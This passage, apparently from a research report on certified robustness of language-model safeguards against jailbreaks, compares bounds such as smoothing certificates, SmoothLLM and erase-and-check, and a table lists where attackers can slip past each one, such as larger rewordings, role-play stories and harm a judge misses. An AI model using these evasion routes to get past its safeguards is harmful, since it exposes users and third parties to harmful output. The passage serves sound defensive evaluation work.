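A valid certificate holds against these attacks within its stated set because the proof covers every prompt in the set, even one chosen after studying the model, the detector and the noise distribution. The attacker can only look for a prompt outside the set, or for one of the rare certificates that are false because of sampling error. If an attacker can choose among many certified requests, the tester should use a confidence level that covers all of them together.

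The bounds leave very different choices to the attacker:

| Bound | What the attacker may choose freely | Where the attacker can go instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling one prompt | Nothing | Any other wording |
| Average over a distribution | Nothing | Prompts that are rare in the test |
| Smoothing certificate | Any substitutions within the radius | Larger changes, insertions, other requests |
| SmoothLLM's guarantee | Any suffix that a few changed characters break | Suffixes or stories that survive the noise |
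| Erase-and-check | Any suffix up to the length limit | Requests that the filter misses |
| Consensus sampling | The prompt, if enough models are safe on it | Weaknesses that the models share |
| Reference-model cap | Any prompt | Harm that the judge can't recognise in one response |

For the bounds with a limited set, the practical question is how many real attacks fall inside it. Suppose a share s of attack prompts does, and the harm probability there is at most u. If nothing is known about the rest, the average harm over all attacks is at most

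s × u + (1 − s)

If u is one in a million and s is 99%, this is just over 1%. To bring the average down to about one in a million, all but about one in a million attacks would have to fall inside the set, or the operator would need another bound for the attacks outside it.

A certified radius of about two substituted tokens covers very few of the ways people rephrase a request. The rewording that raised Phi-4's estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³ has no word in the same position as the original, so it changes the whole prompt by the measure used in the smoothing certificates. The fluent jailbreaks in the audit by Pratap and colleagues were mostly role-play and invented scenarios, which are even further from a short harmful request.

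An operator could estimate s by checking what share of logged attacks lie within the certified radius of a certified request. The estimate would describe attackers who wrote their prompts before the certificate was public. Once attackers know the radius, they have a reason to make larger changes, so the share within that radius would probably fall.
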